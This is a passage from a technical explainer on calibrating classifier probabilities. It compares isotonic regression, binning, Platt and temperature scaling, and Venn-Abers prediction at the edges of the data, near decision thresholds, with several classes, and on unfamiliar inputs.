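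Four positives in a row are weak evidence for a rate of 1. If the true rate were 0.47, they would occur with probability $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$, so a one-sided 95% lower bound for the rate is 0.47. Raising that bound to 0.95 would take 59 positives with no negatives. For the two negatives in the bottom block, the corresponding upper bound is 0.78. Even these bounds are too tight, because they assume the blocks were fixed in advance, whereas isotonic regression draws them around runs of equal labels.

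Rare classes make the problem worse. In *Reliably Calibrated Isotonic Regression*, Nyberg and Klami observe that isotonic regression produces blocks with few samples and very uncertain estimates, especially on highly imbalanced data. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a calibration set of 10,000 payments contains about ten frauds, and the top block may consist of two or three of them.

This can also happen when the outcome isn't binary. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, fitted isotonic regression to 683 Swedish motorcycle insurance claims, ranked by a neural network's predicted claim size. The last of the fit's 23 blocks contained a single observation, so the expected claim for the highest-ranked policies was the size of that one claim. Wüthrich and Ziegel call this overfitting at the boundary, and they merged the last two blocks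 by hand. They mention cross-validation as a more rigorous way to decide whether to merge blocks, but they considered 683 claims too few for a reasonable test on held-out data.

### Scores beyond the fitted range

Isotonic regression does not determine an output for a score above the highest calibration score, so the result depends on the software. The *IsotonicRegression* class in the Python library scikit-learn can return a missing value (the default), raise an error, or clip the score, which means treating it as equal to the nearest calibration score. The library's tool for calibrating classifiers uses clipping. With clipping, the ten-point fit returns 1 for a score of 0.99 and 0 for a score of 0.03.

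A missing value or an error is inconvenient, but it alerts the user that the calibration set contains no comparable scores, whereas a clipped output looks like any other. But clipping is the least extreme choice that keeps the outputs in order. If the top block has the value 0.8, higher scores could map to any value from 0.8 to 1, and clipping returns 0.8.

### Empty and nearly empty bins

Histogram binning has no such gap at the ends, because its bins cover all scores from 0 to 1. But its outermost bins can be very wide on the logit scale. With 15 equal-width bins, the last one starts at a score of 0.933 (a logit of 2.6) and contains every logit above that.

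A bin may also contain no calibration points. Its observed rate is then 0 divided by 0, and the programmer has to choose a default. If we cut the range of the ten-point example into ten equal bins, the bin from 0.2 to 0.3 is empty. The default could be the bin's midpoint (0.25), the overall share of positives (0.6), or the rate in a neighbouring bin (0 on the left, 1 on the right). All of these are defensible, but none is an estimate of the rate in that bin. An underconfident classifier, whose scores stay near the middle, leaves the outermost bins empty, so an unusually extreme score receives the default.

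Nearly empty bins are more dangerous because their output looks like a measurement. In this example, eight of the ten bins contain exactly one point, and each returns 0 or 1.

Which bins have too little data depends on the classifier. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, calibrate models that label every pixel of an image. Overconfident models score most pixels close to 0 or 1, so with equal-width bins, the end bins hold many pixels and the middle bins few. Viti and Holler instead use equal-mass bins, extending the first down to 0 and the last up to 1. Each output is then based on a reasonable number of points, but the last bin still gives the same value to every score above its lower edge, including scores higher than any in the calibration set.

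### Infinite log loss

A single wrong output of exactly 0 or 1 makes the log loss infinite. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, argue that isotonic regression is almost certain to produce such an output if the test set is large enough. They assume that a new input has some chance of scoring below every calibration point and that such an input has some chance of being positive, which they call realistic. As the test set grows, it will eventually include such a positive, and isotonic regression will give it a probability of 0.

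With 1,000 calibration points from the same source as the test data, about one new input in 1,001 scores below them all. If 2% of these low-scoring inputs are positive, roughly one test input in 50,000 is a positive with a predicted probability of 0, which makes the log loss infinite. A test set of 150,000 contains at least one such input with probability 95%. In practice, a smaller test set is enough, because scores within the bottom block also get a prediction of 0.

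Vovk and colleagues also tested this on the Adult dataset of census records. They trained six kinds of classifier on 4,000 records, calibrated them on 1,000 and tested them on the remaining 43,842. Isotonic regression had an infinite log loss with all six, while Platt scaling had losses between 0.49 and 0.55. They also reported the Brier score, which limits the penalty for any one prediction. With naive Bayes, isotonic regression had a better Brier score than Platt scaling (0.433 against 0.467). Both measures are scaled so that a constant output of 0.5 has a loss of 1. An infinite log loss means that at least one output of 0 or 1 was wrong, but it doesn't measure how many were.

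Many programs avoid infinite log loss by keeping outputs between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. A confident mistake then has a log loss of $-\ln\varepsilon$, which is 6.9 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 13.8 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. Test results can depend heavily on $\varepsilon$, which doesn't come from the data. Vovk and colleagues call such capping ad hoc and leave it out of their comparison.

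### Smooth calibrators far from the data

Platt scaling and temperature scaling have no last block, so their confidence keeps rising with the logit. At a temperature of 2, a logit of 6 gives 0.953 and a logit of 20 gives 0.99995, whether or not the calibration set contained any logit above 6. Platt's softened targets don't prevent this, because a rising sigmoid still comes arbitrarily close to 1. On the ten points, the curve fitted to the softened targets already gives 0.93 at a score of 0.95, which is above the upper target of 0.875. Vovk and colleagues state that the softened targets confine the outputs to the range between them (0.167 to 0.875 for the ten points), but this cannot hold for every score. The softened targets do keep the log loss finite, because the sigmoid never reaches 1 at a finite logit.

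Very large logits are common for inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data and how to mitigate the problem*, explain why for ReLU networks, whose units return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. From some point on, $\alpha x$ stays in a single region, so the logits are

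$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + c_k ,$$

where $v_k$ and $c_k$ belong to class $k$ in that region. Unless two classes share the same $v_k$, for almost every $x$ one class has the largest $v_k\cdot x$, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The softmax probability of that class therefore approaches 1.

Dividing the logits by a temperature divides all the leads by the same number, so the leads still grow without limit. Temperature scaling can therefore raise the input size at which extreme confidence appears, but it can't prevent it. The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, as sums of money or sensor readings can for practical purposes. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem alone doesn't determine how confident a network will be on images.

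Clipping protects against such inputs if the top block contains both labels, which, by the rule for the top block, requires the highest-scoring calibration point to be negative. Suppose the ten-point example had an eleventh point with score 0.97 and label 0. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm would merge it with the four positives below it, and the top block would return 4/5 = 0.8. An input with a logit of 20, or of 2,000, would then also get 0.8. This limits confidence, but the output doesn't fall as the input moves further from the data. If the true rate there is 0.3, an output of 0.8 is still badly overconfident. Without the eleventh point, the limit is 1, and clipping gives less protection than a smooth curve would.

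### Outliers in the calibration set

One label could lower the top of the map from 1 to 0.8, so the map can depend heavily on individual calibration points. Rüping (2006) showed in *Robust Probabilistic Calibration* that Platt scaling and isotonic regression are both sensitive to outliers, and found that methods from robust statistics can significantly improve the results. *Probability Calibration Trees* describes the improved method as a modified version of Platt scaling.

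The two calibrators react differently to outliers. Suppose the eleventh point has a score of 0.999 instead of 0.97, perhaps because somebody mislabelled an obvious positive. Ordinary Platt scaling fitted to the other ten points has a slope of about 1.65 and maps scores of 0.10 and 0.95 to 0.03 and 0.99. Adding the eleventh point cuts the slope to 0.08 and maps the same scores to 0.49 and 0.58, which makes the calibrator nearly useless. The log loss of a confident mistake grows in proportion to its logit, so only an almost flat curve keeps the loss on this one point low.

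Isotonic regression uses scores only for their order, so a negative at 0.999 has the same effect as one at 0.97. Either one lowers the top level to 0.8 and leaves the other levels unchanged. But a single label can still change the output for many scores. If the point at 0.10 were positive instead of negative, the bottom level of 0 would disappear, and every score from 0.10 to 0.60 would get 0.5.

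In a calibration set of several thousand points, one outlier usually has little effect on a two-parameter curve, but the label of the highest-scoring point still determines whether isotonic regression returns exactly 1 for the highest scores. A negative example with a very high score may be a labelling mistake, but it may also be the only evidence in the calibration set that high scores can be wrong. In the second case, a robust method that gives it less weight would restore the overconfidence.

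### Less extreme edge blocks

The simplest remedy is add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to every block. The top block of the ten points then returns (4+1)/(4+2) = 0.83, the bottom block returns 0.25, and the middle block stays at 0.5. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before seeing the labels, the smoothed value is the expected rate after seeing them. The correction shrinks as blocks grow, so a block of 59 positives would return 0.98 rather than 1.

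Smoothing also allows the odds formula for label shift to correct the edge blocks, because the formula cannot change values of exactly 0 or 1. If the prevalence falls from the example's 60% to 10%, the formula lowers the smoothed value from 0.83 to 0.27.

Vovk and colleagues report a similar fix in a footnote, proposed by a reviewer of their work. It adds two dummy points to the calibration set before the fit, a negative with an infinitely high score and a positive with an infinitely low one. On the ten points, the top block then returns 0.8 and the bottom block 0.33. Merging the top block with its neighbour instead, as Wüthrich and Ziegel did, gives 6/8 = 0.75. This is drastic with only three blocks, and merging at both ends would leave a single block with the value 0.6.

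Another option is label smoothing, which fits the isotonic map to softened targets such as Platt's. Allikivi and Kull (2019), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Isotonic Calibration*, found that isotonic calibration tends to be overconfident and that label smoothing improved its calibration, and that of a related method, in more than 90% of the cases they studied. They point out that smoothing also lowers confidence where the outputs were already underconfident, and that it leaves the map as jagged as before. Smoothing also ignores block size, so with Platt's targets a top block of one positive would return 0.875, the same as a top block of four.

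Allikivi and Kull therefore propose a Bayesian version of isotonic calibration. It puts a prior on non-decreasing, piecewise linear maps, draws maps at random, and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the labels better. Ordinary isotonic regression uses only the best-fitting non-decreasing map. For a small top block of positives, many maps with values below 1 fit the labels almost as well as a map with the value 1, so the average is below 1. In their experiments, the Bayesian method was on average better calibrated than ordinary isotonic regression. It was slow on large datasets, so Riis (2019) developed a faster version in *Bayesi isotoonilise kalibreerimise algoritm ja selle optimeerimine*.

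All these methods are designed to give the best estimate of the rate. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024) argue in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification* that when an overestimate can be extremely harmful, every output should lean towards underconfidence rather than just be right on average. For the top block of the ten points, a cautious user might prefer a value closer to the lower bound of 0.47 than to 0.83.

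### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction builds the smoothing into the fit and returns two probabilities instead of one. ("Abers" comes from the initials of Ayer and his four co-authors.) It uses the fact that the new input's label must be either 0 or 1, and tries both. For a new score of 0.99 and the ten calibration points, it works as follows:

1. Add the new score to the calibration set with label 0 and fit isotonic regression. The new point merges with the four positives below it, and the value at 0.99 is $p_0 = 4/5 = 0.8$.
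2. Replace the label with 1 and fit again. The top block now consists of five positives, so $p_1 = 1$.
3. Return the interval from 0.8 to 1.

Vovk and colleagues prove that, of the two probabilities, the one computed with the true label is perfectly calibrated. The true label isn't known in advance, but the two probabilities are usually close when the calibration set is large. The proof requires the new input to come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and a score beyond the fitted range is a reason to doubt that it does.

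Many applications need a single number $p$. If the true label is 1, using $p$ instead of $p_1$ adds $\ln(p_1/p)$ to the log loss, and if it is 0, using $p$ instead of $p_0$ adds $\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}$. Vovk and colleagues choose the $p$ that makes the two additions equal, which minimises the larger of them:

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}.$$

Here this gives 1/1.2 = 0.83, the same as add-one smoothing, because both methods return $(k+1)/(k+2)$ when the top block consists of $k$ positives and the new score lies above it.

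The table compares the methods on two scores outside the range of the ten points.

| Method | Score 0.03 | Score 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression with clipping | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling ($T = 0.60$) | 0.003 | 0.9995 |
| Platt scaling with softened targets | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Isotonic regression with two dummy points | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Isotonic regression with add-one smoothing | 0.25 | 0.83 |
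| Venn-Abers interval | 0 to 0.33 | 0.80 to 1 |
| Venn-Abers merged value | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The merged value never reaches 0 or 1, so its log loss is always finite. In the experiment with 1,000 calibration records, its log loss was lower than Platt scaling's for all six classifiers. For naive Bayes, it was 0.484, compared with 0.553 for Platt scaling. Another version, which splits the training data into several parts, calibrates on each part in turn and combines the results, did better still. The method is also fast. The two fits can change only when the new score passes a calibration score, so a program can compute all the possible results beforehand and look up the right one for each new input.

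The width of the interval can't be used to detect unusual inputs. Scores of 0.96 and 0.999999 both get the interval from 0.8 to 1, because isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores and both come last in that order. A score in the middle of the top block gets a wider interval. At 0.75, an imaginary negative has only one positive below it in the block to pool with, so $p_0$ is 0.5 and the merged value is 0.67. The width depends on how much one more label could change the fit at that place in the order, not on how far the new input is from the calibration data.

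## Why can stepped outputs mislead near a decision threshold?

A stepped calibrator can mislead near a decision threshold because its output jumps at the edge of a block and stays constant inside it. Many systems act only on whether the calibrated probability is above or below the threshold, so an error matters only if it puts the probability on the wrong side. Silva Filho and colleagues calculate the threshold by dividing the cost of a false positive by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. If a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8.

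### The jump at the edge of a block

In the ten-point isotonic fit, the output must rise from 0.5 to 1 somewhere between scores of 0.60 and 0.70. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes a typical convention, a right-continuous step function that keeps each value until a higher block begins. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) also allows jumps only at observed calibration scores. The output then jumps at a score of exactly 0.70. With a threshold of 0.8, the system rejects an input with a score of 0.66 but accepts it if a slight change in the input raises the score to 0.71.

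Temperature scaling also reverses this decision. With $T = 0.60$, its output rises from 0.75 to 0.82, reaching 0.8 at a score of 0.697, almost exactly where the isotonic map jumps. Any fixed threshold has this effect on inputs close to it. But temperature scaling's outputs are both visibly close to the threshold, whereas the isotonic map's outputs of 0.5 and 1 make the input look like a clear case each time. A system that sends every input with an output between 0.7 and 0.9 to a human reviewer would therefore send this one both times with temperature scaling and neither time with the isotonic map.

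A small drift in the scores can therefore change many stepped outputs by a large amount. Suppose 1,000 inputs have scores spread evenly from 0.60 to 0.70, and all the scores then rise by 0.05. About half of the decisions change under either calibrator, but the average output rises by 0.25 with isotonic regression and by 0.07 with temperature scaling. A user who relied on the isotonic outputs would expect 250 more positives.

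The position of the jump depends on very few labels. If we refit without the point at 0.60, the top block starts at 0.55. If we instead refit without the point at 0.70, it starts at 0.80. The score at which temperature scaling reaches 0.8 also moves when we remove a point, but it stays between 0.62 and 0.72.

The bootstrap measures this instability more fully by repeatedly drawing ten points at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and refitting the calibrator each time. In about 46% of samples, the lowest accepted score is still 0.70. In 29% it falls to 0.55 or lower, and in the remaining 25% either it rises to 0.80 or higher or no score reaches the threshold. A calibration set of several thousand points would give a much more stable cutoff, but only the labels near the jump contribute to that stability.

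### The plateau inside a block

Now take one bin of a histogram calibrator. Suppose that the true rate climbs evenly from 0.70 at the bin's lower edge to 0.94 at its upper edge, and that the inputs are spread evenly across the bin. With enough data, the calibrator returns the average rate, 0.82. With a threshold of 0.80, the system accepts every input in the bin, although the true rate is below 0.80 for about 42% of them:

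$$\frac{0.80-0.70}{0.94-0.70} \approx 0.42.$$

The output is perfectly calibrated, since 82% of the inputs that receive it are positive, and the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Someone who sees only the output can do no better than accept all of these inputs. The decisions are worse than they could be because the score has been discarded. If a false negative has a loss of 1 and a false positive a loss of 4, accepting the whole bin gives an average loss of 4 × 0.18 = 0.72 per input. Accepting only the inputs with a true rate of at least 0.80 would reduce it to 0.62.

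*Spline-Based Probability Calibration* (Lucena, 2018) describes a related problem with precision, the share of accepted inputs that are positive. If a user sets the cutoff so that the precision is $p$, an input that barely clears it is quite likely to have a probability of being positive below $p$, because precision is an average that also includes the inputs far above the cutoff.

A shift of scores within the bin can make even the average wrong. Suppose that three quarters of the new inputs fall in the lower half of the bin, where the average rate is 0.76, and one quarter in the upper half, where it is 0.88. The bin's true rate is now

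$$0.75 \times 0.76 + 0.25 \times 0.88 = 0.79,$$

which is below the threshold. Rejecting the whole bin would now be cheaper than accepting it, but the calibrator still returns 0.82 and the system still accepts every input.

Histogram bins keep the widths the user chose, even as more calibration data is added. Isotonic regression splits a block once there are enough labels to detect that the rate rises within it, so a wide plateau usually means that the calibration set is small or the true rate is flat.

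### Ties and missing levels

Inputs in the same block are tied, which is a problem when a team can't review them all. If two reviewers can each take one of the four inputs in the top block of the ten-point example, they can't use the isotonic output to choose between them. The simplest solution is to keep the original score and use it to break ties.

Ties do not always destroy useful information. The ten points contain 24 pairs of one positive and one negative. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the usual measure of ranking, is the share of these pairs in the right order, with each tie counted as half. The raw scores put 21 pairs in the right order, so their AUC is 21/24 = 0.875. After isotonic regression, 20 pairs are in the right order and four are tied, so the AUC rises to 22/24 = 0.917.

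Berta and colleagues prove that isotonic regression never lowers the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on its own calibration set. The ROC curve plots the share of positives accepted against the share of negatives accepted at every possible cutoff. Isotonic regression keeps only the cutoffs on the curve's convex hull, which is the best curve attainable by choosing at random between the original cutoffs. On new data, the scores it merged may still have carried useful ranking, because some of the ordering violations that led to the merging were due to chance.

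In *Calibration Where It Counts*, Sood (2025) proposes several checks for whether a plateau is real. One is within-plateau concordance, the share of a block's positive–negative pairs in which the positive has the higher raw score. A value well above 0.5 suggests the block hides a useful ranking. In the histogram bin with rates from 0.70 to 0.94, the expected value is 0.64.

This check can find ranking lost within an isotonic block only if it uses labels that were not used to fit the calibrator. Isotonic regression would have split a block at any point where the upper part had a higher rate of positives than the lower part, so concordance within a block is never above 0.5 on the calibration set. In the middle block of the ten points, it is 0.25.

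Sood also suggests counting how often a block stays flat in bootstrap refits, and calculating the smallest difference in rates that the data could detect. The second calculation helps guard against trusting a plateau too soon. We would need about 160 labelled points in each half of the histogram bin to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.76 and 0.88 at the usual 5% significance level.

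With a stepped map, a large change in the threshold can also leave every decision the same, while a small change can alter several. In the ten-point fit, every threshold above 0.5 leads to the same decisions, because the next level is 1. If a false positive goes from being twice as bad as a false negative to 1,000 times as bad, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.999, but the system still accepts every score from 0.70 upwards. If the threshold falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the system also accepts the four points in the middle block.

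At a threshold of exactly 0.5, the decision for the whole middle block depends on whether the program tests for "at least 0.5" or "more than 0.5". This can plausibly happen, because 0.5 is the standard threshold when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and two calibration points with different labels are enough to create a block with that value. Larger calibration sets usually produce more levels, but the number of levels grows more slowly than the number of points.

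### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, the traditional method fits one isotonic map for each class against all the others, then divides the $K$ outputs by their sum so that they add up to 1. This can change the predicted class. For example, if a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and their maps return 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15, dividing by the sum of 0.90 gives 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The prediction has moved from the first class to the second.

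The separate maps cause the reversal, since dividing all outputs by the same number changes their values but not their order. The second map returned 0.45 because 45% of the calibration points in that block belonged to the second class, but the final 0.50 doesn't correspond to any such count. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that the normalised probabilities may not be calibrated in a multi-class sense. With small calibration sets, all the maps may return 0, in which case their sum is also 0 and the outputs can't be normalised.

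Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, tested this method on 75 classifiers for seven image and text datasets. The clearest loss of accuracy in their detailed results was for BERT, a language model they trained to sort Reuters news articles into 52 classes. Its accuracy fell from 95.90% to 94.61%, about 25 more errors on roughly 1,900 test articles. The calibration set had only about 600 articles, fewer than 12 per class on average, so each map was fitted to very few positive examples. On the same task, the accuracy of XLNet, another language model, fell only from 94.40% to 94.29%. BERT's accuracy rose slightly, from 75.13% to 75.19%, when it sorted newsgroup posts into 20 classes.

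The separate isotonic maps harmed the probabilities more than the accuracy. On five of the seven datasets, they had a worse average rank for log loss than no calibration. The exceptions were the two datasets with ten classes or fewer. Log loss heavily penalizes outputs near 0, so some of this harm probably comes from the lowest blocks rather than from changes in the predicted class.

Arad and Rosset examine three alternatives. The simplest pools the data from all classes and fits one shared map. A shared non-decreasing map cannot reverse the order of two classes, though it can tie them. Their first new method, NA-FIR, also uses a shared map but chooses its levels to minimise log loss after the outputs are divided by their sum. It had the best average rank for log loss on five of the seven datasets. The problem is no longer convex, so the method searches for good levels by random trial, which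 took about 15 minutes on the two largest calibration sets, compared with seconds for temperature scaling.

Their second method, SCIR, sorts each input's classes by probability and estimates the chance that the true class is among the top one, the top two, and so on. Subtracting consecutive estimates gives the probability of the class at each rank. SCIR often had the lowest ECE for the top class, but it can change the order of the classes and took about two hours on ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes.

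Berta and colleagues propose a ROC-regularised version of isotonic regression that repeatedly divides the space of probability vectors into regions and returns the observed class frequencies in each. It allows a new division only if thresholds on the original probabilities could have separated the same groups. Enforcing this condition in full would rule out every division, so they check it only at the splits the algorithm makes. On problems with three and four classes, the algorithm stopped at about the point where log loss on test data was lowest, while unrestricted binning went on to overfit. The method protects the classifier's ranking, but its outputs still have jumps and plateaus because it is a binning scheme.

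### Smoother maps and their costs

The easiest way to soften a step is to interpolate linearly across the gap between two blocks, as scikit-learn does when predicting from an isotonic fit. In the ten-point example, a score of 0.66 then maps to exactly 0.80 instead of 0.5, which just reaches the threshold. One program can therefore accept a case that another rejects, even though both used the same ten labels, and no calibration point between 0.60 and 0.70 supports either decision.

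Interpolation has little effect when the calibration set is large. If 10,000 calibration scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, neighbouring scores are only about 0.0001 apart, so the plateaus stay flat and the map still rises almost vertically between them. Rossellini and colleagues prove a guarantee for isotonic regression, but it assumes that every new score receives the value of one of the fitted blocks, so it doesn't directly cover interpolated outputs.

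A spline removes the plateaus too. It joins pieces of cubic curves into a smooth map, and a penalty on curvature keeps the map from following every label. Lucena compared this kind of calibrator with older methods on two problems. In the first, a random forest predicted deaths in hospital from measurements taken during a patient's first day in intensive care. In the second, a naive Bayes classifier predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows log loss on test data.

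| Calibrator | Hospital deaths | Income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2525 | 0.7448 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.2592 | 0.3976 |
| Platt scaling | 0.2535 | 0.4287 |
| Spline on the original scores | 0.2442 | 0.4032 |
| Spline on rescaled scores | not tested | 0.3934 |

On the hospital data, the spline was the only calibrator that improved on the raw scores. Lucena attributes the poor isotonic result to visible steps, some overfitting and a bad fit at low scores, so the steps may not be the only cause. On the income data, the spline beat isotonic regression only after Lucena stretched the scores near 0 and 1 with a transformation similar to the logit. Isotonic regression needs no such transformation because it uses only the order of the scores. Lucena's algorithm also doesn't require the curve to rise, so a higher score can receive a lower probability. *Probability Calibration Trees* describes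 a 2011 method by Jiang and colleagues that avoids this by drawing a smooth, increasing spline through representative points from an isotonic fit.

Other methods keep the isotonic fit but loosen its constraint. Nearly-isotonic regression penalises decreases instead of forbidding them, and ENIR combines several such fits. Sood proposes a version of the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm that permits decreases between neighbouring points up to a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, the middle block of the ten-point example changes from 0.5 throughout to 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.45. The four points are no longer all tied, but a score of 0.35 now receives a higher probability than a score of 0.60, and with so little data the looser fit mostly follows noise.

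Sood's other main proposal requires the map to rise by a minimum amount near important thresholds. A required rise of 0.05 between neighbouring points would turn the middle block into 0.425, 0.475, 0.525 and 0.575. This restores the classifier's ranking, although the labels in that block contradict it. To avoid inventing a slope, Sood requires one only where the difference between neighbouring blocks is significantly above zero. Neither of the two differences in the ten-point fit passes this test at the 95% level, so the method would leave the plateau unchanged. Sood gives no experimental results for these methods, so it is unclear how often they would improve real decisions.

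### A smooth map can still have the wrong level

Smoothing solves one of the problems with the histogram bin. Suppose a smooth calibrator follows the true rate exactly, from 0.70 at the bin's lower edge to 0.94 at its upper edge. When new inputs cluster near the lower edge, each still receives its correct probability, and the system rejects those below 0.80.

Suppose the inputs are evenly spread again, but the true rate at every score falls by 0.10. This could happen because the labels or the mix of inputs behind each score have changed. The rates now run from 0.60 to 0.84, and only about 17 of every 100 inputs in the bin have a true rate of at least 0.80. The histogram calibrator still returns 0.82, so the system accepts all 100, including 83 that it should reject. The smooth calibrator still returns values from 0.70 to 0.94, so the system accepts 58, including 42 that it should reject.

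The smooth map does better here only because it already kept the system from accepting the 42 inputs with the lowest scores. Its outputs are 0.10 too high at every score, and its smoothness doesn't reveal the error. Even without a shift, a smooth curve of the wrong shape gives wrong outputs. On the hospital data, Lucena found that Platt scaling fitted the low scores well but fitted badly between 0.4 and 0.8.

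## What happens to unusual inputs that receive ordinary scores?

A calibrator that reads only the score gives an unusual input the rate of the familiar inputs that share its score. Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that input $x$ is positive. With plenty of calibration data, the output at score $s$ approaches

$$g(s) = \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\eta(X)\mid S=s\bigr],$$

the average of $\eta$ over all inputs with that score in the calibration population $P$. A structural outlier of a kind that never occurred in $P$ has no part in this average, whatever its own $\eta$ is. When lottery offers and newsletters shared a block, reweighting could repair the average because the calibration set contained both. A kind of input that is absent from the calibration set leaves nothing to reweight.

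Smooth calibrators have the same weakness. With several classes, temperature scaling uses all the logits rather than one score, but it still gives the same output for any two inputs with the same logits.

### A missing field in a well-filled block

Suppose a lender's classifier scores the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. For an applicant who is otherwise typical, the logit is 2.2 minus 0.1 for every thousand dollars of existing debt. An applicant with $20,000 of debt has a logit of 0.2 and a score of 0.55. If a new branch's form doesn't ask about debt and the lender's program replaces the missing value with 0, the same applicant gets a logit of 2.2 and a score of 0.90.

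That score falls in a block with 1,000 calibration applicants, 900 of whom repaid, so the calibrator returns 0.9. The score passes a range check because 0.90 is very common. The 95% interval for the block's repayment rate is narrow, from about 0.88 to 0.92. A Venn-Abers interval would usually be narrow too, since one more label hardly changes the rate in a block of 1,000. But both intervals are based on applicants whose debts the lender knew. If the classifier was right about people with a debt of $20,000, this applicant's probability of repaying is 0.55.

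The lender may not notice for a long time. If the branch's applicants make up 5% of the block and 60% of them repay, the block's repayment rate falls only from 0.90 to 0.885. Among 1,000 new loans, chance alone could cause a drop of that size.

The size of the error depends on the default value. If the program had filled in an average debt of $18,000, the typical applicant from the new branch would score 0.60. A calibrator that returned 0.60 would be about right for the branch as a whole, but still wrong for most individual applicants.

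### Unseen subtypes of familiar classes

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured this kind of failure on photographs. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog" or "fruit", using some subtypes of each category, and tested them on other subtypes. An unseen breed of dog should still be labelled "dog", so every test image had a valid label.

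Their largest dataset, ImageNet-25, has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes for training and 3,872 unseen ones. A ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, correctly classified 91.0% of new images from seen subtypes and 60.7% of images from unseen ones. Its average confidence fell much less, from 93.4% to 82.3%, so ECE rose from 2.5 to 21.7 percentage points.

Su and colleagues then fitted two calibrators, temperature scaling and vector scaling, on held-out images of the seen subtypes. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. The table shows ECE in percentage points for the ResNet-50. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are smaller sets of natural and man-made things, with two seen and two unseen subtypes per category. iNaturalist-25 contains species from 25 biological orders, half of them unseen.

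| Dataset | Seen, temperature scaling | Unseen, no calibration | Unseen, temperature scaling | Unseen, vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 1.4 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Living-17 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
| Nonliving-26 | 1.6 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 1.4 | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Temperature scaling helped on every dataset, most of all on iNaturalist-25. But the network was already overconfident on seen species there, with an ECE of 10.3, and much of the improvement came from correcting this. The difference between unseen and seen ECE fell only from 9.0 to 6.9. On ImageNet-25, the network was already nearly calibrated on seen subtypes, so fitting the temperature to the calibration images required little reduction in its confidence. Vector scaling transferred worse than a single temperature on three of the four datasets, perhaps because its extra parameters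 fitted details of the seen subtypes.

A larger temperature would have removed most of the error. Su and colleagues fitted one on the unseen images, using those images' labels, and got a value of 2 to 3 instead of 1.2 to 1.7. This lowered the unseen ECE to between 2 and 5 but raised the ECE on seen subtypes to about 10, so no single temperature suits both groups.

Even the right temperature would not restore the ranking of correct predictions above wrong ones. On ImageNet-25, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time for seen subtypes, but only 78% for unseen ones. A system that answers only when its confidence is high would let through many more errors on unseen subtypes. An increasing map from confidence to probability can't fix this because it keeps the predictions in the same order.

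Clear images of unseen subtypes are a good example of unusual inputs with ordinary scores. For comparison, Su and colleagues damaged images of seen subtypes, with noise and blur for example, until accuracy fell as much as it had on unseen subtypes. Averaged over the four datasets, confidence dropped by 17.3 points on the damaged images but only 9.9 points on the unseen subtypes.

Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the category. With 117 dog subtypes in training, accuracy on unseen dogs was 96.0% and ECE was 2.2. With three subtypes of big cat, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3% and ECE rose to 80.6. The dataset has a separate category for other cats, and the network may have put many of the new big cats there. To test whether variety in the training data matters, Su and colleagues raised the number of seen subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number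 of images fixed. The difference between unseen and seen ECE fell from 31 to 23 points.

The main figures come from single training runs, although a second run gave similar gaps. Su and colleagues did not test isotonic regression or histogram binning. Both would learn the rates of the seen subtypes, as temperature scaling does, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

### Unfamiliar and atypical inputs

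Earlier work found the same pattern with other kinds of unfamiliar input. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2020) trained a classifier to recognise gender in photographs of one age group. Its predictions with 99% confidence were 12 times as likely to be wrong for people from an unseen age group as for people from the group it was trained on. Calibration reduced these confident errors, and an ensemble of calibrated networks did best overall.

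Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, replace the division into familiar and unfamiliar with a continuous measure. They define the atypicality of an input as

$$a(x) = -\max_y\, \ln P(X=x \mid Y=y),$$

so an input is atypical if it would be rare in every class. A photograph of a golden retriever has low atypicality, and an origami hog has high atypicality. Rare members of the training distribution also count as atypical, so this is a problem even without a shift.

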